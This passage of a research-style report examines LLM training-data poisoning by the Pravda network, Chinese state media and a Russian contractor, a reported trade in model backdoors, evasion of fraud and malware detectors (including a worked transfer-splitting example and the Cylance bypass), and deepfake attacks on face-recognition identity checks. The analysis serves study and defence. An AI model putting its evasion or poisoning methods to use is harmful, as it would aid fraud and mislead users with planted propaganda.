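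This is good evidence that Pravda rarely displaces better sources, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. An invented event is a data void because no reputable newspaper covers it until someone decides to debunk it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void on purpose, but they argue that a network trying to exploit such gaps would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda translates everything. However, translating everything is also an easy way to fill gaps without knowing where they are.

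### What reaches the training data

Pravda's pages have reached Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training data. Each monthly release holds around two billion items. DFRLab found about 40,000 English-language Pravda articles there by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier, and cites the 250-document result as a reason for alarm. The comparison works better for obscure claims than for an article about NATO, which has no rare trigger phrase and competes with a huge amount of honest writing on the same subject.

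DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from Pravda. Its completion test needs a large model that developers have not yet trained to behave as a chatbot, and the one it chose, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, has a knowledge cut-off in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles. DFRLab therefore used older propaganda. It gave the model the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model produced the rest almost verbatim. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. It had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them.

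Web design also affected what Common Crawl captured. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that spread state media, built many sites whose articles load only when a browser runs the page's code. Common Crawl doesn't run such code, so its copies of the pages DFRLab checked contained no article text. Press releases on the same network were plain text, and the model could recite one from Chinese state television. It also recalled a company's phone number and web address from a paid announcement. A criminal might plant a false bank helpline number in the same way, although DFRLab's example involved no fraud.

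Developers can filter out propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded domains under EU sanctions, including those of the Pravda network. Any list of excluded domains will always be incomplete, because the network keeps adding domains and its claims spread to other sites. *Link by link*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, counted 919 outside sites that linked to Pravda articles between July 2024 and July 2025.

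### Chinese state media in training data

The best evidence on state content in training data comes from China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) started with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. It compared these with the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl. It counted two documents as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences to suggest copying.

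About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched, around 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a filter that removed those sites would miss most of the matching text.

Waight and colleagues then tested whether training on such text changes a model's answers. They further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, whose original training included little Chinese, on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, or on random Chinese web text. A copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles answered Chinese-language questions about China more favourably than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text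 had a weaker effect. After 64,000 examples, the copy trained on scripted news answered that China was not an autocracy, while the one trained on web text still answered that it was.

For commercial models, they had to rely on comparisons between languages. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, and nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time, but showed no such preference on questions that weren't about China. With another language model as the judge, the figure ranged from 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. Across 37 countries whose languages are largely exclusive to them, models' answers in the local language also tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less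 free.

These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. The results for commercial models could also partly reflect what ordinary people write in each language. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because scripted news had a stronger effect than web text in the Llama experiment. However, nobody outside the companies knows how closely that experiment resembles their training. A model's language is also an unreliable guide to its politics. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, tested four open models that share a base model but were further trained for different language communities. The Russian-oriented model rejected Kremlin claims most strongly, and the Ukrainian-oriented one resisted them least when asked in Russian.

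The *Nature* paper gives no evidence that Beijing was trying to influence language models. Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been "indirect and unintentional". They worry that governments will now see a reason to influence the models on purpose.

### Project 2026 and a reported Chinese trade

A Russian contractor has apparently planted content for chatbots. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg report, describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. A plan called Project 2026 includes copies of Wikipedia for Germany and Armenia, to which staff would add pro-Russian material. The German copy already had 200,000 pages. Each month, staff were to edit 100 articles and "train" six AI platforms on them.

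It isn't clear what "train" means here. The English translation in *Projects 2026*, published on the blog of the exiled Kremlin critic Khodorkovsky, adds a monthly target of 500 but gives no unit. The agency can't train another company's model directly, but it could publish pages for crawlers to find. Its staff could also paste articles into chatbots, though this would affect other users only if the companies later trained on those conversations.

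The files are probably genuine. Most lack the agency's logo, but European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the files were real, and old internet records confirmed that 42 websites visible in the screenshots had existed. Bloomberg also found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, which their hosting provider suspended on 9 June 2026. The evidence that the plan worked is much weaker. The figures are a contractor's own targets and progress claims, and Baker and Bengani identify no chatbot whose answers changed. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the foundation that supports Wikipedia, doubts that such copies can last without many editors. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, worries more about smaller languages, where AI companies have fewer specialists to catch manipulated sources.

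Evidence of a commercial trade is weaker still. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China*, an incident-database entry summarising reports from April 2026, describes a covert industry that puts false data and backdoors into large models, misleading consumers and disrupting markets. The summary is AI-generated and names no seller, buyer, price or affected model. A market for false product pages would not be surprising, since companies already pay to rank higher in search results. Selling backdoors would be much more serious, but this entry isn't enough to establish that anyone does.

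### Whether this is data poisoning

Misleading pages that a chatbot only retrieves don't count as data poisoning, because the model doesn't learn from them. Most of what the two Pravda audits found may therefore not be poisoning, even where a chatbot repeated a Pravda article as fact. Pages that contain hidden commands are a different kind of attack.

Text that does enter training is harder to classify. One argument for calling it poisoning is that it affects the model and misinforms people in the same way whatever its author intended. Intent is also hard to prove, and a government can always claim that it was writing for human readers. Waight and colleagues describe the mechanism as conceptually similar to poisoning, with or without intent.

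But it seems better to require that someone meant to change a model's answers, even if they also hoped for human readers. Without intent, the term would cover almost any institution that publishes a great deal. The same researchers found signs that public-health advice on vaccine schedules also shapes models' answers, and it would be odd to call that advice poison. Limiting the term to false text doesn't solve the problem, because an honest newspaper's mistakes would then count as attacks.

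By that standard, the Chinese articles influenced models but were not an attack. The Social Design Agency's plan shows intent, and the work on its German site can reasonably be called an attempt. Pravda is probably an attempt too, though the evidence of its purpose is indirect. Neither has a proven effect, so they can count as attempts but not as documented cases of poisoning. Researchers could learn more by repeating the Llama experiment with Pravda's articles, or by running DFRLab's completion test on a large open model trained after 2024.

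## Evasion of fraud and malware detectors

In an evasion attack, a fraudster adjusts their own payments until the trained model lets one through. This doesn't require corrupting the model's training data, which is called poisoning. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, consider evasion a more pressing threat to fraud detectors than poisoning, because payment companies handle so many transactions that even a large group of fraudsters would struggle to affect the training.

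### The smallest change that works

A fraud model divides all possible payments into those it flags and those it lets through. The decision boundary lies between them, where the score equals the bank's cut-off, t. If a payment x scores t or more, evasion means finding the smallest permitted change that brings the score below t:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ in A(x), subject to f(x′) < t

Here x′ is the changed payment, d measures the size of the change, and A(x) is the set of changed payments that the attacker could actually make.

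Much of the early research on this problem used images. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, and an attacker can alter all of them slightly without anyone noticing, so A(x) contains almost every image close to the original. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can compute the gradient, which here means how much the score would change in response to a small change in each pixel. He then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that helps him, and together these shifts change the model's answer.

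A thief has much less room to alter a payment. A transfer has only a few details, and the bank computes many of the model's inputs from the account's history, which the thief can't edit. The altered payment must also bring him money. A transfer of €1 would get past almost any detector but would be worthless to him. He therefore tries to get as much money as possible while keeping f(x′) below t, and the smallest change is not always the best way to do this.

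### Splitting a transfer

Suppose a bank scores each payment by adding 0.004 points per euro, 1.5 points if the payee is new, and 1 point if the payment is made at night. A payee counts as new for a month, and the bank flags any payment that scores 4 or more.

Suppose a thief with access to a customer's account tries to send himself €700 at night. The transfer scores 2.8 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 5.3, so the bank flags it. In the daytime it would score 4.3, which is still too high, and he would have to reduce the amount to just under €625. But he could instead send two daytime transfers of €350. Each scores 1.4 + 1.5 = 2.9, so neither is flagged and he gets the whole €700.

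The bank can catch the split by replacing the amount in the formula with the total that has left the account in the past 24 hours, including the new payment. The first €350 still scores 2.9 and goes through. The second brings the total to €700 and scores 4.3. The thief keeps the first €350 but probably gets nothing more if the bank then calls the customer. The thief could wait more than a day between transfers, so banks also compute totals and counts over a week or a month.

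These features also make the boundary harder for the thief to find. If the customer paid a €300 bill that morning, even the first €350 transfer scores 0.004 × 650 + 1.5 = 4.1. But the features also flag honest customers, such as one who pays her usual €700 rent and then sends €10 to a new friend, which scores 4.34.

### The 2020 experiments on bank transfers

Members of the Milan group tested evasion by itself before the poisoning experiments. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) used two sets of real transfers, from 2012–13 and 2014–15, and added synthetic frauds, as the later study did.

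The simulated thief again has malware on a customer's device and sends only transfers that pass his surrogate model. He has seen a month of the customer's payments and controls only the amount and time of each transfer. The bank flags the most suspicious 1 per cent of payments, about as many as its staff can inspect.

Carminati and colleagues tested the attack with four levels of attacker knowledge. The black-box thief trained his surrogate model on the older data and knew nothing about the detector. Another thief had the bank's own training data, and a gray-box thief knew how the bank computed its features. The white-box thief had an exact copy of the detector. The table shows the black-box results for two strategies: twenty transfers of €2,500 per victim, or five of €15,000. "Victims noticed" means those for whom the bank flagged at least one transfer.

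| Detector | Ordinary fraud missed | Evasive transfers missed, 20 × €2,500 | Victims noticed | Evasive transfers missed, 5 × €15,000 | Victims noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 63% | 93% | 62% | 68% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85% | 44% | 88% | 22% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 80% | 69% | 87% | 26% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 100% | 0% | 98% | 5% |
| Anomaly detector combined with random forest | 10% | 54% | 100% | 84% | 36% |
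| Banksealer, the bank's own system | 89% | 95% | 6% | 75% | 26% |

Carminati and colleagues summarise the evasion rates as 60 to 100 per cent, though the lowest result, for a thief with the bank's data, was 45 per cent. These rates leave out every transfer that the surrogate rejected, so they are easy to misread. Against the random forest, the thieves planned to steal €4 million in transfers of €2,500 and got about €651,000. The white-box thief's 100 per cent rate is true almost by definition, since he sent only transfers he already knew would pass.

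Banksealer missed nearly nine in ten ordinary frauds in the researchers' test (first column), so a thief hardly needed to evade it. Evasion made the most difference against XGBoost and the neural network, which otherwise caught most fraud. The thief ran a high risk of discovery against the random forest, which is why Carminati and colleagues consider the attack impractical against a good detector.

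Splitting was also less effective than the two €350 transfers might suggest. The random forest missed about the same share of small transfers as large ones, so making twenty transfers instead of five gave it four times as many chances to detect the fraud. Extra knowledge made little difference unless the attacker had a full copy of the detector.

The newest of these transfers dates from February 2015, and the surrogate model was trained on data from the same bank's customers, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The finding that the thief depends on the account's history probably matters more today than the exact rates.

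### Newer tests on cards and loans

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, attacked a logistic regression model trained on public records of European card payments from 2013. They used a quick gradient method that moves every input by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction makes the model's answer worse:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

With ε = 2.2, the share of fraud that the model caught fell from 92 to 56 per cent. A random forest trained on the same data also missed 34 (94 per cent) of the 36 altered records it was tested on.

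A thief probably couldn't make these payments. In the example printed by Fok and colleagues, a thief could easily lower the amount from 19.73 to 17.53 and shift the time by 2.2 seconds, but 28 other numbers also move by 2.2 each. The publisher of the data had blended the original payment details into these numbers to protect cardholders, so outsiders can't tell which real payment, if any, would produce the altered ones. The 94 per cent may not carry over to other data either. When Carminati and colleagues tried gradient attacks directly on their computed features, two methods fooled a neural network at least 98 per cent of the time, but only 16 per cent of the altered records also fooled a random forest.

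*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters whether altered records could be real. Financial records have to obey rules. For example, a card can't be partly Visa and partly Mastercard, and a loan's monthly instalment has to follow from its size, interest rate and term. The study changed inputs to a small neural network by at most 0.1 on a standardised scale, which for a numerical field is a tenth of a standard deviation. It then counted the predictions that changed on valid records, averaged over three runs.

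| How the attack handled the rules | Loans | Online card payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored them, with invalid records thrown out afterwards | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Repaired the record after each step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Repaired it, and changed only fields that an attacker could influence | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

Judging by the reported dataset sizes, each run tested roughly 26,800 loans and 11,800 card payments. Limiting the loan attack to fields that applicants fill in themselves did not weaken it, because those fields include some of the most useful information, such as income and the purpose of the loan. The same limit almost stopped the card attack, because the card model relied more on information that a thief can't change. Checking records for validity is a weaker obstacle by itself. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, a 2026 study of attacks on tabular data, found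 that making an attack obey validity rules took little extra time.

The loan result is less alarming than it looks, partly because the model was poor. FraudBench measures performance by PR-AUC, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks more of the bad cases above the good ones. The model scored only 0.308 before any attack, and a random ranking would score about 0.20 because one in five loans in the data defaulted. The counts include every changed prediction, not just bad loans that the model newly approved, and they don't measure profit. Lenders can also check applications by asking for payslips. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) acknowledges that its simulated attacks don't fully account for such checks or for what borrowers would gain.

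### The Cylance bypass

Malware is easier to disguise than a payment because its author can add content that doesn't affect how it runs. In 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Sydney company Skylight Cyber used this technique against PROTECT, a BlackBerry Cylance antivirus product that relied heavily on a neural network.

Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) describes how researchers bought a copy of Cylance's antivirus, PROTECT, and took it apart to see what influenced its scores. Cylance had given certain families of legitimate programs special treatment to avoid false alarms. The researchers copied pieces of text from one of these programs, an online game, and attached them to malicious files. The malicious code stayed the same, but the score of the WannaCry ransomware rose from −1,000, the worst possible, to 545.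 PROTECT also failed to stop the altered malware when the researchers ran it.

Accounts of the success rate differ. Vice reports that about 84 per cent of 384 malicious files went undetected. The researchers put the rate at close to 90 per cent in a post quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. Cylance found 50 per cent in its own tests, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The centre, which publishes warnings about software flaws, considered the attack easy at either rate. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, also issued an alert, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019). Cylance automatically sent customers a fix on 21 July, three days after learning of the problem.

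The researchers demonstrated the bypass on their own copy of a product that was protecting real customers at the time. They needed only a good guess about how the developers had dealt with false alarms, not gradients. A bank's fraud model would be harder to study this way because nobody can buy a copy.

### What criminals seem to do

The Cylance bypass fits the argument that Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) make in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no real incident that involved gradients or the kind of altered inputs that researchers study. They then obtained data from a security company whose model looks for phishing pages, which imitate a real company's site to steal passwords. In July 2022, the model's results were uncertain for about 9,000 pages, which were sent to human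 experts.

Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found decades-old tricks. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reproduces their tally for 100 pages, of which 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 used cropping. Some pages used several of these tricks, all of which a person can do in an image editor.

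The effort required probably explains much of the gap. Researchers usually measure an attack's effort by the number of queries, but criminals also care about their own time. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector. The winning team used only 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an algorithm.

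The company, however, supplied pages that its model was unsure about, so the sample would not include pages that had fooled the model completely. An attack that changes a page as little as possible would often end up close to the model's decision boundary and might appear in the sample, but a careful attacker would change the page more to be safe. Apruzzese and colleagues say of their thesis that they "cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for network intrusion detectors, but it cites their work, so it adds no independent evidence about criminals.

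### Whether trial and error counts

Lunghi and colleagues describe how a fraudster could probe a bank's fraud detector without any mathematics. He makes payments with stolen cards and sees which payments the bank blocks. He loses some cards, but with enough of them he may learn which payments the detector classifies as normal.

A fraudster who searches for a payment that he can make and the model won't flag is attempting evasion by the formal definition, even if he doesn't know that a model exists. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* treats an attacker without access to gradients in much the same way, as someone who makes random changes and keeps the best.

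This definition is too broad because it covers a great deal of ordinary crime. If every modest fraud counted as an attack on AI, the term would apply to most competent fraudsters. Thieves kept payments below fixed limits long before banks used machine learning, and many test a stolen card with a small purchase just to see whether it still works.

A better test is whether the thief changed his behaviour in response to the detector. A run of declined payments, each slightly smaller than the last, followed by many payments just below the first amount accepted, is good evidence that he did. A single transfer of €350 is not good evidence, since the account might have held only €360. The phishing study has the same difficulty with blurred logos, and notes that certainty would require asking the attacker.

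Any count of cases therefore depends heavily on the definition. Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence could support a count of zero if only gradient attacks qualify, or many pages a month from one company if any trick that confuses a model qualifies. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews "real-world" examples, mostly from MITRE's catalogue, and notes that some were attacks on real products by academics who meant no harm. It seems best to count a case of evasion as documented only if there is evidence that a criminal adjusted the input to the detector and that the detector then missed it.

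### Defences and false alarms

The bank in the worked example could stop both €350 transfers by lowering its cut-off from 4 to 2.9. It would then flag every daytime payment of €350 or more to a new payee, including legitimate ones. If one in a thousand of these payments is fraudulent, staff would investigate 999 legitimate payments for each fraudulent one. A bank that can inspect only 1 per cent of its payments would have to ignore other alarms to investigate these.

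Evasion itself also makes alarms less useful. In Fok and colleagues' experiment, the attack reduced the share of alarms that were real fraud from about 17 per cent to 11 per cent, because the model caught fewer frauds while honest customers set off about as many alarms as before. This means that false alarms per fraud caught rose from roughly five to eight.

Adversarial training is meant to move the boundary more selectively. The bank generates evasive records, labels them correctly and trains the model on them. In FraudBench, this raised the neural network's PR-AUC under attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on loans and from 0.412 to 0.453 on online card payments, slightly better than the undefended model scored without an attack. However, those tests used the same kind of attack as the training, and Lunghi and colleagues warn that such training often gives little protection against other kinds. It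 can also make the model less accurate on ordinary payments, with no benefit in return if nobody is attacking it. The similar defence against the Milan poisoning attack also caused more false alarms.

Simpler input checks did worse. FraudBench tested one that pulled extreme values back to within three standard deviations of the average before they reached the model. This made no difference on loans and lowered the PR-AUC on card payments to 0.367. Attackers design evasive payments to look ordinary, so these have few extreme values to correct, and reducing an unusually large amount may remove a useful sign of fraud.

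In its fix, Cylance added checks for tampering, trained the model not to let a few features outweigh the rest, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Ashkenazy doubted that Cylance could do this without bringing back the false alarms on games that the special treatment was meant to prevent. The CERT Coordination Center expected attackers to find other features to exploit and advised customers to use other kinds of detection alongside the model.

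Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as a series of layers, each of which combines models with other methods. The early layers block high-volume attacks, including attempts to learn the system's limits through repeated queries. The system also delays its final decision, so a spammer can't easily tell which change affected the result. A bank could similarly hold a suspicious transfer for a few hours without giving a reason, but honest customers whose payments were held would also have to wait without knowing why.

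## Defeating face recognition in identity checks

A thief who takes over someone's bank account has to make payments that fit the owner's habits. A new account has no habits to imitate, so some criminals open one in another person's name. Many banks accept new customers through a phone app, where models check whether the face on the screen matches the photo on the identity document. Using a false face to fool these models is a form of evasion.

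### Document, face and liveness

The customer first photographs a passport, identity card or driving licence. Software reads the details and looks for signs of forgery. Criminals may use a stolen document or generate a fake one. Group-IB, a security company, cites a news report alleging that a service called OnlyFake sold realistic fake IDs for as little as $15, and that some passed the checks of a major cryptocurrency exchange.

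Next, the customer takes a selfie, and a face-matching model compares it with the photo on the document. The model turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and training makes these lists similar for two pictures of the same person. If a is the list for the selfie and b the list for the document, the software accepts the match when

d(a, b) < t

where d measures the distance between the lists and t is a limit that the bank or its supplier has chosen. A lower limit keeps out more impostors, but it also rejects more honest customers who have aged since the photo.

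Suppose the limit for a match is 0.6 and the thief's face lies 1.0 from the victim's. His own selfie wouldn't match her document. A blend halfway between the two faces would lie 0.5 from each. He can submit the blend as his selfie and leave her document alone, or paste it into a copy of her document and take an unaltered selfie. A real blend won't be exactly halfway, but it only has to come within the limit.

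The liveness test checks that the customer is present. Face matching can't show this, since a photo copied from social media would match too. Some apps prompt the customer to blink, smile or turn their head. Others look for signs of a fake in the picture, such as the flatness of paper or the pixels of a screen.

### In front of the camera or behind it

A fraudster can hold a photo, a mask or a second screen up to the camera, or replace the live camera feed to the app with a prepared video. The industry calls the first method a presentation attack and the second an injection attack, which is unrelated to prompt injection.

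A liveness test built to catch a video played on a screen in front of the camera may miss a video fed straight into the app. When a camera films a screen, the picture often contains glare, visible pixels or the edge of the device, and the test looks for these. An injected video contains none of them. *GoldFactory / GoldPickaxe* (2026), an advisory from the Bangladeshi government's cybersecurity team, BGD e-GOV CIRT, explains that a liveness test inspects the frame it receives, not how the frame arrived. A better liveness model doesn't necessarily help. If the video is a genuine recording of the victim, the face matcher correctly identifies the face, and the movements are those of a living person, though they were recorded earlier and somewhere else.

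Unpredictable prompts make prepared video less useful. If an app asks for three movements in a row, each drawn from five possibilities, there are 125 possible sequences, and a single recording fits only one. But face-swapping software can put the victim's face over the fraudster's own while he follows the prompts. Group-IB says such tools work in real time from a single photo. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes criminals matching a face swap to a stolen or generated document and feeding the swapped video into the live check.

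### Shanghai, Thailand and Indonesia

Criminals were replacing camera feeds well before the current generation of AI tools. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that Shanghai prosecutors charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018. The group bought personal data and high-definition photos on an online black market, then used an app to make the faces nod, blink and open their mouths. A specially prepared phone sent this video to the government's identity check instead of the picture from its camera.

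After passing the check, the group used a shell company to issue fake tax invoices with a face value of 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million). The group's profit and the tax lost by the state were presumably much smaller. The newspaper reports no sentence, but the prosecutors' account is enough to treat the case as documented.

The criminals behind GoldPickaxe got victims to record themselves, so they didn't have to animate photos. Group-IB's *Gold Rush is back to APAC* describes this malware, which posed as Thai government apps, including one for pensions. It prompted victims to scan their faces and photograph their identity cards, and it intercepted their text messages, which could contain a bank's login codes. Group-IB found the earliest traces in October 2023, three months after Thailand began enforcing face checks in banking.

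The Thai police said that criminals were installing banking apps on their own Android phones and using captured face scans to get past the checks and into bank accounts, though Group-IB itself had seen no documented case. The police statement gave no total for victims or losses. The evidence from Vietnam is weaker. In February 2024, news emerged of a person there who had completed a face scan in a malicious app and lost more than US$40,000. Group-IB thinks the app was probably GoldPickaxe because the scan was so unusual, but it had no direct evidence that the malware had reached Vietnam.

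GoldPickaxe has since returned. A July 2026 advisory from BGD e-GOV CIRT describes an Android version disguised as a Chinese video player, with one sample targeting 118 banking apps. The malware can falsely report that a scan failed so the victim records another. According to the advisory, this group's successful thefts average US$1,700, far less than the loss in the Vietnamese case, and total at least US$3 million a year in one region. These figures come from threat-intelligence tracking, not police or court records.

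An Indonesian financial institution reported a deepfake fraud in late August 2024 and asked Group-IB to investigate. Group-IB counted more than 1,100 attempts, from 45 devices, to pass the face check for loan applications. The fraudsters took photos from stolen IDs, changed details such as clothing and hairstyle, and submitted the altered images, which should match the ID photos very well because they were made from them. Some of the devices also had software for replacing the camera's feed.

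Group-IB says the fraudsters got around the institution's defences and refers to more than 1,100 fraudulent accounts, so some of these attempts worked. It doesn't say how many led to a loan. Its estimate of US$138.5 million in losses across Indonesia is extrapolated from the institution's fraud rate of 0.05 per cent. Group-IB applied that rate to 166.2 million adults and assumed an average loan of US$5,000. Those numbers multiply to US$415.5 million, exactly three times the published estimate, and the company doesn't explain the difference. Both figures also rest on the assumption that every attempt ends in a loan.

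Other vendors' counts need similar care. Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* reports Group-IB's later count of 8,065 attempts at one institution between January and August 2025, again without showing how many succeeded. BetaNews' *Deepfake fraud attempts grow over 2,000 percent* takes its headline figure from Signicat, which sells identity checks. Signicat surveyed 1,200 people in finance and payments, who could only report fakes that somebody had noticed.

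### A conviction in Amsterdam and arrests in India

The best evidence comes from a Dutch court. In May 2024, the finance minister told parliament that a recently reported theft involving face recognition had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën*, 2024). A year later, the bank ABN AMRO was investigating dozens of accounts that a man in Amsterdam had opened in other people's names.

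Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* reports that the court found a man had opened 47 accounts. Sometimes he submitted a selfie that blended his face with the one on the ID document. Other times he put a blend on the document, or pasted in a photo of the victim from social media or an earlier data leak. He got some of the documents by advertising a flat to rent and asking respondents for a copy of their ID. His phone contained a method for getting round Jumio, a commercial identity-checking service.

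According to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), the man claimed that he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had controlled his computer remotely. The judge noted that the faces in the applications shared his hair, beard and face shape, and that places where he had stayed appeared in the background. Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026) dates the verdict to June 2026. The man received thirty months in prison, six of them suspended, and must pay the bank just over €13,000. The full loss was larger, because criminals posing as a bank's helpdesk used the accounts to take money from people.

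This case clearly counts as documented evasion, because the man altered his pictures to pass the identity check and it accepted them dozens of times.

Police in the Indian city of Ahmedabad say a gang used fake videos to pass face checks for Aadhaar, India's national identity system. The gang allegedly turned victims' photos into short videos of blinking faces and played them on a screen in front of the camera, NDTV's *Gemini To Meta* reports. Police say this let the gang change the phone number linked to a victim's identity, receive the victim's login codes, open bank accounts and apply for loans. NDTV's *Interstate Gang Used Deepfakes To Commit Aadhaar Loan Fraud, Busted* reports that police first arrested four people and then three more. The allegations have not been proven in court.

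The gang took a relatively small sum, which investigators put at 1 million to 1.5 million rupees a year, according to Techlusive's *How AI deepfake scam used Aadhaar to take loans without victims knowing* (2026). At 25,000 to 50,000 rupees per loan, that is about 20 to 60 loans a year. Investigators also found that some operators of the official Aadhaar equipment had helped for a commission, so the liveness test may not have been the only safeguard that failed.

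India's Home Ministry issued a national warning in June 2026 that fraudsters also record people's faces during ordinary video calls, according to ETV Bharat's *AI-Generated Deepfake Being Used To Bypass KYC, Facial Authentication* (2026). A victim who never installs malware may therefore still supply the blinks and head turns that a liveness test requires. The warning did not include a count of cases.

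### Who or what accepted the face

Many deepfake frauds involve no face-recognition model. In March 2026, two men in England each received 27 months in prison for their part in a fraud and money-laundering scheme. *Basingstoke man jailed after using deepfake technology to launder money* (McGachy, 2026) links the scheme to overseas romance fraudsters. The deepfakes deceived the victims themselves, as happens when a fake executive on a video call persuades an employee to transfer money. These crimes can cost far more than a fraudulent loan, but they don't count as attacks on AI because they deceive a person rather than a model.

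Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) reports that police arrested a man in Murcia, Spain, on suspicion of trying 38 times to get digital signature certificates in the names of more than 30 people. He allegedly showed a forged ID card in video calls with the issuer, used software to change his face to match it, and used coloured lights to imitate the card's security features. During one call the software failed for a moment and his real face appeared.

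An employee, software or both may have judged those calls, and the man was trying to deceive a model only if software was involved. Police haven't said how many attempts succeeded, so for now this is at most an attempted attack on a model. A success could have been serious, because a certificate issued to the wrong person is still technically valid and anyone relying on it would see a genuine signature.

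### Device checks, signed video and human review

Device checks examine the phone instead of the face. An app can look for signs of a virtual camera or a modified operating system, and the phone's hardware can confirm that its software is intact, a check called attestation. BGD e-GOV CIRT advises banks to flag any session that passes the liveness test but fails the device check. Some honest customers with modified phones would also fail, so a bank would probably want to send them to another check rather than reject them.

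The Indonesian institution already had protections of this kind, but the fraudsters got past them by running several copies of its app on one phone, each appearing as a separate device. The copies shared technical details, which helped Group-IB connect them. More than 1,100 attempts came from 45 devices, or about 24 each, so a simple limit on applications per device would have caught most of the attempts if the institution had been able to recognise the copies as one phone.

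Feed authentication guards more directly against a replaced camera. In principle, the camera's hardware signs each frame with a secret key, and the bank accepts only video with a valid signature. This would have stopped the attack using the Shanghai phone, but not the Ahmedabad gang, who pointed a genuine camera at a screen. The table lists what each defence should stop if it works as intended.

| Attack | Looking for screens and masks | Unpredictable movements | Signed video |
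|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo held up to the camera | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prepared video on a second screen | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Live face swap on a second screen | Yes | No | No |
| Prepared video in place of the feed | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Live face swap in place of the feed | No | No | Yes |

Human reviewers can catch mistakes that a model misses. Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank* reports that the Amsterdam fraud came to light through an account for which the passport showed a woman and the selfie showed a man. The bank's check had accepted the pair, although most people would have noticed the mismatch immediately. But nobody can stay alert through thousands of genuine selfies. At the Indonesian institution's fraud rate, a reviewer would see about 2,000 customers for each fraudster, so it makes more sense to review the cases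 that device checks flag.

Group-IB recommends that banks consider requiring a branch visit for large transactions and for loans to new customers. A visit avoids relying on a remote camera to verify the customer, but it costs money and is inconvenient for people who live far from a branch. It also depends on honest staff, and the Aadhaar operators who took commissions were dishonest.

### Whether a state was involved

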